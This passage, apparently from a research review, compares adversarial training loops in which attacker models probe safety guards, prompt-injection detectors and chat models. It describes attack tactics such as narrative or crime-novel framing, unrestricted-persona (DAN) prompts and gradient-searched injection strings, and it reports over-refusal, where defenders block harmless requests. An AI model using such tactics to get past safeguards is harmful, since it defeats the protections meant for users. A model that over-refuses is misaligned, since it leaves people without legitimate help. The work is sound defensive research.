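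DuoGuard's largest gains came after the first round and in languages other than English, especially Spanish and German. Only 13% of the new synthetic texts in that round were English, so the round also changed the mix of languages. In a separate experiment without an attacker, Deng and colleagues added French texts to an English training set, and F1 on the French version of one benchmark rose from 51.3 to 65.2. An attacker that never learned might therefore have produced much of DuoGuard's improvement. The main results don't include a run with such an attacker. They also don't show how often the actual attacker fooled the classifier in each round or how varied its texts were.

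AgentPolicyForge trains a 14-billion-parameter guard model for ten rounds on tool calls that an AI agent proposes in response to an attacker's requests. The attacker is a frozen Claude model that draws on an archive of 18 written strategies. The archive stays fixed in one run and grows in the other as new strategies prove useful. Shang and colleagues then test both guards on the same saved tool calls. Attack success rate (ASR) here means the share of harmful episodes in which a forbidden call gets through.

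| Guard | ASR | Harmless episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% |

About three quarters of the fall in ASR happened without any new strategies. On a second test set, drawn from scenario groups absent from training, ASR fell from 17.1% to 9.2% with the fixed archive and to 7.9% with the growing one. The difference between the two archives could be due to chance.

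Even the gain from new strategies is smaller than it appears in the table. The guard rates each call "pass", "verify" or "block", in increasing order of severity, and only "block" stops the call. The guard trained with the growing archive stopped 15 attacks that the guard trained with the fixed archive let through, but the fixed-archive guard had marked 13 of those "verify". If calls marked "verify" also count as blocked, the fixed-archive guard has a slightly lower ASR, 2.8% against 3.0%. Under this rule the untrained guard misses only 3.2% of attacks, though it blocks 14.6% of harmless episodes, compared with 12.5% for both trained guards. Ten rounds of training seem mostly to have made the guard block attacks that it would previously have marked "verify".

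The archive gained its first new strategy in round 4, reached 25 strategies in round 8 and then stopped growing. Only four of the seven additions produced attacks that worked where the old archive had failed, and they produced six such attacks in total. The other three passed a looser test. The growth may have stopped because the guard had become hard to beat, or because the attacker was frozen and could not generate more new strategies. ASR on the test sets didn't fall in every round, so the endpoints in the table don't show some of the changes between rounds.

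A third comparison is *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which trains a detector of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a web page or other data that an AI system reads. The detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed a hidden instruction, so the detector flags the text. Training makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions, while keeping it able to repeat the key when the text is clean.

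DataSentinel's attacker is a search procedure, not a language model. It uses the detector's gradients to search for one string of tokens that lets the detector still repeat the key when the string is placed before a hidden instruction. The attack must also work on the system the detector protects. Each round has ten search steps followed by 500 training steps for the detector. The miss and false-alarm rates both fall with more rounds and are close to zero from three rounds on.

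Liu, Jia and colleagues also trained a version without the search, and report that it performs much worse against attacks designed to evade it. But the same loop helped much less when they applied it to an ordinary classifier that labels text as clean or contaminated. The averages below cover seven tasks, with misses measured on one strong, optimised attack.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
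| Ordinary classifier, no adaptive attacker | 72% | 34% |
| Ordinary classifier, trained in the loop | 53% | 29% |
| Secret-key method, no training | 7% | 9% |
| Secret-key method, trained in the loop (DataSentinel) | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary classifier also trained for three times as many steps in the loop, so the attacker may not account for all of its improvement. Most of DataSentinel's advantage comes from the secret key, which works fairly well even without training. The first two rows are more relevant to someone training a conventional guard model.

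### Reading a cross-play table

When a guard stops improving against its current attacker, the two may have converged, may be improving at the same pace or may be cycling through earlier strategies. A cross-play table can distinguish these cases. The attack success rates below are invented. In both examples, attacker 1 trains against guard 1, guard 2 then learns to block attacker 1, attacker 2 trains against guard 2, and so on.

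| | Race: guard 1 | Race: guard 2 | Race: guard 3 | Cycle: guard 1 | Cycle: guard 2 | Cycle: guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker 2 | 55% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 70% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Every attacker succeeds 40% of the time against the guard it trained on, so the two training curves look identical, but the rows differ. In the race, attacker 1 does worse against each new guard. In the cycle, its success rate drops to 10% and then returns to 40%, because guard 3 has the same weakness as guard 1. The cycle is the earlier game with two attacks, where attackers 1 and 3 write attack A and attacker 2 writes attack B. If training had settled, each new row and column would look like the previous one.

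*FORK* has the most complete table of this kind for a guard. Its guardrail is a language model that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions and explains each rejection in a message the attacker can read. Each update revises a library of written skills, such as a reminder to reject an outcome again when the agent tries to reach it another way, and leaves both sides' weights unchanged. The table covers four attackers and five guardrails, including the initial one. An attack counts as successful if any of five attempts succeeds.

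The average ASR fell during the first two guardrail updates and then levelled off. An old weakness can return without raising the average, so the individual entries matter.

The second attacker's results hint at a cycle, in which an old attacker regains success after a guardrail update. This attacker succeeded on 31.2% of tasks against the second updated guardrail. Its rate against the third must have been at least 39.1%, because the fourth attacker reached that rate and *FORK* names the second attacker as the strongest against that guardrail. The increase of about eight points could easily be noise, since it amounts to only about five of the 65 tasks and the paper reports a single training run. The researchers chose the second updated guardrail for deployment over the two later ones because it had the lowest average and worst-case ASR.

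Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 and found the opposite pattern. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks written against earlier ones, and attacks written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. The remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had not yet fixed. If training had been going in cycles, many of them would have been new.

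*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a guardrail that checks prompts against a list of written rules. In each of four rounds, an attacker built from language models rewrites harmful requests, with up to 30 attempts at each, to get past the guardrail and draw a harmful answer from a weakly protected chat model. Another model then reads the successful attacks and adds rules. The share of requests on which the defence held rose from 0% to 45%. The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1, which understates the difficulty of attacking the guardrail because it leaves out the requests on which the attacker never succeeded.

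Huang and colleagues found that later guardrails blocked more of the attacks from earlier rounds. This is good evidence that the guardrail didn't forget earlier attacks. But the old attacks had all beaten the guardrail of their own round, so that guardrail scores zero on them by construction, and almost any change to it looks like progress. The same is true of the matching entries in the 2022 comparison. The test also leaves out new attacks on old guardrails, which would show whether the attacker had improved.

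They describe the outcome as a "practical equilibrium". The results don't support this well, because the defence was still improving in the last round and the attacker still succeeded on 55% of requests. The attacker also started afresh in every round, so it had little chance to grow stronger. A fixed benchmark would have made the guardrail look much more effective. On JailbreakBench, for example, the initial guardrail already blocked 96% of the attacks, and the final one blocked 99%.

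### Keeping old attacks in training

In the hypothetical cycle, guard 3 would have kept its protection against attack A if it had been trained against both attacker 1 and attacker 2. Most of these experiments keep old attacks in some form.

| Study | Rounds | What changes in the guard | What changes in the attacker | Old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 3 | Weights | The attack method | All stay in the training data |
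| Liu, Jia and colleagues | 3 | Weights | One string of tokens | Dropped after each round |
| Deng and colleagues | 2 | Weights, from scratch | Weights | All misses stay in the pool |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 | Written rules | Nothing carries over | Rules against them stay |
| Shang and colleagues | 10 | Weights | Archive of strategies | Some saved examples return |
| *FORK* | 4 per side | Written skills | Written skills | Old attackers return as opponents |

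Only *FORK* measures how much this helps. Before each update, its training loop solves the cross-play table as a game, much as the double oracle method does. To update the guard, it picks the mixture of saved attackers with the highest success rate against whichever guard resists that mixture best. In the invented cycle, this puts half the weight on attack A and half on attack B. That mixture succeeds 25% of the time against every guard, whereas any single attacker drops to 10% against at least one. In the race, attacker 3 is the strongest against every guard, so it gets all the weight. The procedure therefore brings back old attackers only when training against them is still useful, though *FORK* adds a small chance of choosing any of the others. It uses at most three opponents per round.

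The next table shows results on a separate benchmark when the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The last column gives the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Guardrail | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explains its refusals | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against the initial attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
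| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Trained against a mixture of all attackers | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Training against an attacker that kept learning did not lower the attack success rate (ASR) more than training against a fixed one, unless the guardrail also faced the older attackers again. If this holds up, a developer who trains against an adaptive attacker but drops its earlier versions may gain little extra protection. However, each result with training comes from a single run, and the differences of about five points could partly reflect chance in how the skills developed.

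In the first row, an untrained guardrail that never explains its refusals stops slightly more attacks than the fully trained one. The benefit of training here was that the guardrail could explain refusals, and so help legitimate users, without giving the attacker useful hints.

The value of old attacks is harder to isolate in the other experiments. The guardrail of Huang and colleagues keeps its old rules when it gains new ones, so forgetting was unlikely. False alarms could increase as rules accumulate, but Huang and colleagues tested harmless prompts in every round and found that the number of false alarms stayed very low. Shang and colleagues mix in saved examples with both the fixed and the growing archive, so comparing those runs doesn't measure the effect of the saved examples. DataSentinel reached low error rates without using old attacks, but its three rounds leave little time for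 forgetting.

### What two to ten rounds can show

A short run can show that a guard and an attacker have not reached an equilibrium, because it only has to find one attacker that does better. DataSentinel comes closest to testing this directly. After training, Liu, Jia and colleagues froze the detector and ran a new search for attacks against it. The search could change the whole text, while the training attacker could change only one string, but it had no access to the secret key. The detector missed at most 6% of these attacks for every task except sentiment analysis. When the protected system was judging sentiment and the attacker wanted a different sentiment judgment, the detector missed 87%. In that case the attacker can succeed with misleading content alone, without inserting a separate instruction that the detector could react to.

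The error rates had already levelled off during training, so the plateau did not reveal this weakness. Other detectors have similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each of a group of filtering detectors got past all of them.

A short run can't show that training has settled. In the game with two attacks and step sizes of 0.1, the players needed about 32 steps to complete one cycle. Ten steps cover less than a third of that cycle, and four cover an eighth. In a run that short, the classifier may seem to improve steadily on one attack while it is heading toward neglecting the other. A cross-play table reveals a cycle only if the run is long enough for an old weakness to return.

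The number of test cases matters as well. With 65 tasks and an ASR of around 35%, the standard error is about six points, while two of the three gains by successive attackers in *FORK* were 1.6 points. If each attacker faced a separate sample of tasks, it would take about 6,800 tasks per attacker for a gain of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Reusing the same tasks reduces that number but doesn't account for variation between training runs. The intervals that Shang and colleagues give for their comparison of archives also cover only the variation from the choice of test cases. Repeating a four-round experiment ten times might therefore be more informative than extending it to forty rounds.

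There is even less evidence on update schedules. DataSentinel gives its detector 50 training steps for each step of the attacker's search. The min-max theorems call for the reverse, a classifier that updates more slowly than the attacker, although the two kinds of step are hard to compare. Liu, Jia and colleagues varied both step counts and found poor results when either was too small. They describe results as consistently good above about 100 attacker steps or 300 detector steps, which seems inconsistent with their default of ten attacker steps.

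These experiments provide very little evidence about attack diversity. None of the six studies' main results measure how similar the attacker's texts are. Only Deng and colleagues change the weights of a language-model attacker, so theirs is the only study in which reward could narrow what such an attacker writes. In DataSentinel, all the attacks in a round share the same string, so they have almost no variety to lose. Its detector still caught nearly all of nine existing kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on, probably because it reacts more to the presence of an instruction than to its wording. An ordinary guard model has to learn the wording, so a narrow attacker would probably be a more serious problem for it.

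## Experiments that train an attacker and a chat model together

Most experiments that reward a language model for successful attacks use a chat model as the defender. They are relevant to safety classifiers because the attacker trains in the same way, and the attacks that earn a reward keep changing as the defender improves.

Whether an attack succeeds in these experiments depends on the chat model's reply, so an attack that gets past a classifier could still fail because the chat model gives a useless answer. In several of these experiments, the judge is a guard model with frozen weights. The attacker gets no reward for a harmful reply that the guard doesn't recognise, so training steers it away from the cases the guard misses, which are the ones someone training a classifier would want it to find.

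### Attack variety against fixed and learning defenders

Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles in Self-RedTeam. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request, which may be harmful or harmless. As the defender, it replies after seeing only the rewritten request. WildGuard, a frozen guard model, labels the request and the reply as harmful or harmless and checks whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns rewards for safe replies and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker earns the opposite. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Every training step updates the shared weights for both roles, and training stops after 200 steps.

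For comparison, they trained an attacker against a fixed chat model. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from the end of each run into a published list of 35 tactics. When the chat model was fixed, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative. Under self-play, the most common tactic was playing down the request with milder wording (29.8%), followed by the narrative tactic (27.6%) and implied harm (24.4%).

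Liu and colleagues summarise each mix by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks using tactic $k$. The number $2^H$ is how many equally common tactics would give the same entropy. It was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 under self-play. Even the more varied attacker relied on five of the 35 tactics for 99% of its attacks.

A learning defender may not fully explain this large difference. The attacker and defender share weights, so the defender's tendency to refuse can carry over to the attacker. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 25% of the requests it was supposed to rewrite, while three Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less.

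The attacker trained alone also often wrote about disinformation campaigns regardless of the original request, which explains some of its repetition. A stricter check on meaning might have prevented that repetition without any change to the defender. The gap was much smaller when counting only harmless requests, about 3.3 effective tactics against 4.9.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar narrowing with their method, AdvGRPO. After 200 steps, their attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. They list this collapse as a limitation of training both models together, but they measured it in runs that trained only the attacker, against a fixed GPT-4.1.

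Both groups therefore found strong narrowing when the defender didn't learn. Tava's attacker also narrowed against a chat model that was learning, so a learning defender doesn't always prevent it. The difference from Self-RedTeam may be due to timing. Self-RedTeam's defender changes at every step, while Tava's attacker trains for many steps before the defender responds, which gives it time to settle on one approach. Self-RedTeam's shared weights could also explain the difference.

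Liu and colleagues offer further evidence that self-play finds new attacks, but it is harder to interpret. The attacks' perplexity under the original model, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 8.62 to 24.74. The lower figure is for the attacker trained alone according to the main text, but for the untrained model according to an appendix table. In either case, unusual wording would raise perplexity even if the underlying tactic were old.

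### How much the attacker's learning helps

A stronger or more varied attacker is useful only if it produces a better defender. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of requests. Both methods included the same kind of ordinary chat examples. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play reduced ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 50.5% to 37.2%. It made almost no difference on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona (10.4% against 10.6%). For the 7-billion-parameter model, self-play made no difference on HarmBench.

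That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's learning, because the defender trained alone never saw rewritten requests, which an attacker with frozen weights could have supplied. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* includes a comparison with a frozen attacker for AdvGame, which trains two separate models. For each request, the AdvGame attacker writes two versions and the chat model writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares those two replies to decide which version was the more successful attack. Both models train on these preferences with a form of DPO.

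The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The "fixed" attacker learned to produce the right format but received no reward for getting past the defender.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
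| AdvGame with GRPO, learning attacker | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training against a fixed attacker produced at least four fifths of the improvement on every benchmark, and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Letting the attacker learn still halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. AgentPolicyForge's result with a guard model was similar, in that most of the improvement came without new attack strategies.

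*MAGIC* gives a less favourable result. Its developers first taught the attacker 20 rewriting strategies from written examples, then alternated between training it and training a chat model. When they instead froze the attacker after the first stage, the trained chat model failed on 12.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered 91.6% of harmless ones. When the attacker kept learning, the chat model failed on 19.8% of the harmful prompts but answered 96.8% of the harmless ones.

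The effect on harmless requests also matters for classifiers, because a chat model refusing a harmless request is like a classifier raising a false alarm. MAGIC also reports results for a chat model trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker. This model matched the 12.7% failure rate on harmful prompts but answered only 49.6% of the harmless ones. Comparing ASR alone would have ranked it above the full method.

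### Updating in turn or at every step

The AdvGame paper argues that training the attacker and the chat model strictly in turn is inefficient and can be unstable, and that training both at once better reflects how attacks shift as models change. But it doesn't compare AdvGame with an alternating version, so its results don't show that updating both at once caused the improvement.

They also object to sharing weights, which Self-RedTeam does, because the opposing goals can interfere and the attacker may start refusing to write attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals in the attacker's role support this objection.

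Bullwinkel and colleagues compare training schedules. Their standard version first trains an attacker against GPT-4.1, then pairs it with an untrained defender and alternates between training the two every ten steps. They changed one part at a time and ran each version three times for 300 steps. The table gives the average ASR and its standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
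|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Alternating every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Rewards combined before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |

Alternating every ten steps gave a slightly lower average ASR than alternating every step, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap, on DAN, is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.8. Ten-step blocks also gave slightly smaller standard deviations on these three benchmarks, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

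Longer blocks made training less stable in the earlier game with two attacks, but that effect does not appear here. The learning rate is only 0.000002, so the opponent may not change enough in ten steps for block length to matter.

The evidence for starting with a trained attacker is somewhat stronger. When training started without one, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 2.2 points higher, about twice the standard error. On WildJailbreak the average was about ten points higher, but the three runs differed so much that this could be chance.

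Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Once nearly all attacks fail, the attacker learns little from GRPO. Giving the attacker a head start plausibly helps by avoiding this problem early in training. It also brings training closer to what the theorems assume, a nearly optimal attacker, but only at the beginning.

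Training against a stronger attacker also seems to make the defender more robust. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, while one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker failed on 31.7%. Their failure rates on DAN were closer, at 24.0% and 25.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Unstable rewards and level rewards

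Training AdvGame with GRPO instead of DPO was unstable. Rewards fluctuated more, and the Qwen defender ended up weaker (last row of the AdvGame table). The Llama defender trained with GRPO had an ASR of 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, but it achieved this largely by over-refusing. It answered only 45.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8% before training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, describe all their GRPO runs as stable, meaning that the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests. This doesn't show whether the attacker's and defender's rewards settled, but the defenders did avoid the heavy refusal seen in AdvGame's Llama run.

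The difference might come from how AdvGRPO combines rewards. It probably doesn't come from alternation, since the AdvGRPO version that switched every step was stable too. AdvGRPO scores several qualities separately, such as whether an attack worked and whether it kept to the original request, and normalises each score before adding them. Adding the scores before normalising raised the standard deviation on HarmBench from 1.2 to 5.0 points.

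The choice of algorithm also changes which other settings help. Generating text with a running average of the weights greatly improved AdvGame's DPO version but made the GRPO version worse, raising ASR on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. This may be because GRPO is designed for text from the current model or a very recent copy, while DPO can learn from text that another model wrote.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' main run, the attacker starts ahead and the defender catches up. The plateau they report at about 500 steps is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because the run ends there and a cosine schedule has by then lowered the learning rate towards zero. The researchers treat the plateau only as a sensible place to stop. They save the defender when the attacker's reward first levels off because they think further training risks fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

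MAGIC tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on and then had increasing difficulty finding better attacks, and the paper concludes that the game had reached an equilibrium. But according to MAGIC's theorem, every reply is safe at equilibrium, and the trained model gave harmful answers to 13.4% of HarmBench requests even when nobody had rewritten them. The rate rose to 35.6% under TAP, a method that searches through rewritten prompts, and to 54.7% under AutoDAN-Turbo. The attacker may have had difficulty improving because it was no longer generating new kinds of attacks.

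AdvGame's results look closer to an equilibrium. Its attacker, with ten attempts at each request, succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests against the trained Qwen defender. PAIR and TAP, which also search for readable prompts, did no better, at 7.2% and 10.0%. GCG, which uses the defender's gradients to find strings that are often unreadable, reached 25.3%. AdvGame keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, so the attacker has little chance of learning attacks like GCG's. Any equilibrium that training approached was therefore between the defender and an attacker restricted in this way.

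### Weakness to unfamiliar jailbreaks

The restriction could also come from the attacker's own tendencies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks explain why their defender did poorly on DAN. Training against the larger attacker cut ASR on WildGuardTest from 23.7% to 1.7%, but on DAN only from 39.3% to 24.0%. When the attacker mostly asks for crime novels, the defender trains on few prompts that assign it an unrestricted persona.

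This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by training defenders against attackers that differed only in the variety of their attacks. Evidence from the other methods is mixed. AdvGame's Llama defender had the same weakness, but worse. Its ASR fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. AdvGame's Qwen defender did much better on DAN, with an ASR of 10.3%. AdvGame's developers didn't report how varied either attacker was.

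Self-RedTeam should support the explanation best, since its attacker spread its attacks across several tactics. Liu and colleagues report that ASR on DAN fell from 39.0% to 22.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But AdvGame tested the released Self-RedTeam model with a different judge and found 36.3% both before and after training. MAGIC also tested a released version and found almost no change, from 32.7% to 32.3%. The disagreement may come from different judges or prompts. Even so, varying attacks across five tactics evidently doesn't guarantee protection against a tactic outside those five.

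### Update schedules compared

Several other projects train both sides. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that, according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, freezes one model while the other trains. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an AI agent against an attacker model that writes tasks for it. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the agent's average reward over several attempts, so it is highest for tasks the agent consistently fails.

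Other projects, including *CoER* (2026) and *CoDeL* (2026), deal with prompt injection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train an agent against such attacks in ARLAS, which Liu and colleagues describe as population-based. The agent faces many past attackers instead of only the latest one, much as *FORK*'s guardrail does. *DACE* keeps old attacks instead of old attackers, and mixes the most threatening ones into the defender's new training batches.

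The table compares the schedules, including the one Tava uses.

| Method | When each side trains | What affects their relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Both roles at every step | The defender's role gets twice as many examples |
| AdvGame | Both models at every step | Both use one learning rate, and the defender gets up to twice as many comparisons |
| AdvGRPO | In turn, ten steps each | Learning rates are equal, but the attacker has a head start and a KL penalty twice as strong |
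| *MAGIC* | In turn, defender first | Each side has its own number of steps |
| *DACE* | In turn, attacker first | The defender also trains on past attacks |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | Both learn from the same set of games | The agent makes several attempts at each of the attacker's tasks |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | In turn, for two rounds | The defender restarts from scratch each round |
| Tava | In turn, for twelve rounds | The attacker takes about ten times as many steps, at ten times the learning rate |

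According to min-max theory, the attacker should learn much faster than the defender. Only Tava's schedule clearly follows that advice. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO give the attacker no more updates than the defender once joint training begins. Self-RedTeam also gives the defender more data than the attacker, because half of the requests go to the defender without being rewritten. AdvGame does too, because each pair of attacks provides one comparison for training the attacker and up to two for training the defender.

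AdvGame and AdvGRPO show that training can improve the defender without a fast attacker. Neither study tried unequal speeds, so their results can't show whether equal speeds are best. AdvGRPO compared one-step and ten-step blocks, but both versions gave the two models equal numbers of steps. Comparing different methods can't settle the question either, because they also differ in their judges, rewards and learning algorithms.

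No published study seems to have varied the update ratio systematically while keeping everything else the same. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four GPUs, so even if using separate models doubled that time, testing five ratios with three runs each would take at most five days on the same hardware.

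## Controlled experiments on why attacks become alike

The joint-training runs did not show why attacks become less varied or whether a defender that learns can prevent it. Theory gives a reason to expect this when an attacker is rewarded only for success, and two studies by Tava trace the change through a training loop, both with a chat model as the defender.

### How reward narrows an attacker

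Suppose an attacker has two attacks, which succeed 40% and 60% of the time, and its reference model writes both equally often. The best-response formula multiplies each attack's reference probability by $\exp(\text{success rate}/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.05$, the better attack gets about 55 times the weight, so the attacker writes it 98% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, it writes the better attack only 60% of the time. The stronger penalty keeps both attacks in use but lowers the average success rate from almost 60% to 52%.

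GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to compare any two outputs of a perfectly trained model. For two attacks with average rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$\log\frac{p(1)}{p(2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(2)}+\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns two attacks equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$, reportedly a commonly used value, makes the better attack more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. More computing time or a better optimizer wouldn't broaden the output, because narrow output is the correct solution to the problem the developer set.

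When two attacks succeed equally often, the last term is zero. The attacker should then produce them in the same ratio as the untrained reference model, at any $\beta$. An attack that the reference model seldom writes therefore stays rare compared with an equally successful one that it writes often.

Real training can narrow a model's outputs further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small language model the same reward for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually "1", which the model already preferred before this training.

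Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a result in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that may explain the extra narrowing. They analyse a simplified model in which every output has its own adjustable score. One policy-gradient step raises an output's score by the learning rate times its probability times its advantage. Suppose the attacker writes attack A 40% of the time and attack B 10% of the time, both always work, and everything else it writes fails. A and B have the same advantage, but A's score rises four times as fast because A comes up four times as often. The KL penalty pulls the two back towards their reference proportions, but only slowly if it is weak.

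The same analysis shows how a step changes the model's entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable its output is. With learning rate $\eta$, probability $p$ and advantage $A$,

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log p,\ p\,A\right)$$

Entropy falls when the outputs that earn the most reward are ones the model is already likely to produce, and it can rise when a rare output earns a high reward. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty and found that 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar rule for how entropy changes under GRPO. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate distorts the size of the change by treating different states as equivalent. This entropy also measures variation in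 the choice of each token, so an attacker could vary its words while repeating one idea.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a generator trained with a KL penalty gives every output a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but that probability can be very small. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, the weaker attack keeps a probability of 2%, so about three quarters of groups of 16 attacks wouldn't contain it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more realistically describes the penalty as only opposing a pressure that the reward creates. Under idealised training without a penalty, the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a constant rate set by their reward difference, so even a small lasting difference eventually leaves only one of them.

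All these results assume fixed rewards. A defender that learned to block the most common attack would change those rewards, and a rare attack could then earn a higher one. Only experiments can show whether this happens fast enough to keep attacks varied.

### Three runs that ended equally narrow

Tava measures narrowing by attack diversity retention (ADR). For each request $b$, let $d_b$ be the average distance between all pairs of attacks the attacker writes for it. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so it is close to zero when the texts mean nearly the same thing. Then

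$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

If three untrained attacks on the red cabinet are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 apart, their average distance is 0.20. If the distances after training are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the average is 0.10 and ADR is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. An ADR above 1 means the attacks have become more varied.

The first study used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and DPO to train a smaller chat model, Phi-4-mini, as the defender. Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates followed by one defender update. The attacker's reward was 1 if a classifier judged the defender's reply harmful and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for novelty. Tava measured ADR on 26 requests kept out of training, with eight attacks on each.

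Before training began, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker still had to be effective, which included raising the success rate of its first attempt by at least ten percentage points. Tava checked this criterion three times in each run.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
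| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. They agreed closely at the end despite starting very differently. ADR rose to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in run 2, while in run 3 it started near 1 and then fell.

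The entropy formula may partly explain the early rises. Over the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of attacks but 10% to 18% of successful ones. A rare kind of attack that succeeds often should increase variety as it becomes more common, then reduce variety once it dominates. But a rise to 1.66 within two updates seems too fast for this to be the only cause, and the first updates were also erratic.

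The final intervals are probably somewhat too optimistic because Tava stopped training after seeing the intervals for all three runs drop below 0.75 at update 22. Values could still rebound, as run 1 had earlier gone from 0.66 back up to 0.83 within two updates. The study also had no comparison run, so it couldn't show whether the defender, the reward or something else caused the narrowing.

### A frozen defender and a slower attacker

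In the second study, Tava added the missing comparisons by training three attackers: one against a learning defender as before, one against a fixed defender, and one against a learning defender with the attacker's learning rate halved. An iteration is one attacker update. The success rates below are for attacks on the held-out requests, always tested against the untrained defender.

| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
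|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The learning defender delayed the narrowing of attacks by about six iterations but did not prevent it. The attacker with the frozen defender reached its lowest point, 0.427, at iteration 15 and then levelled off. The attacker with the learning defender kept narrowing, and by iteration 24 the difference between the two had almost disappeared. Anyone who stopped the experiment at iteration 12 would have concluded that a learning defender preserves most of the variety.

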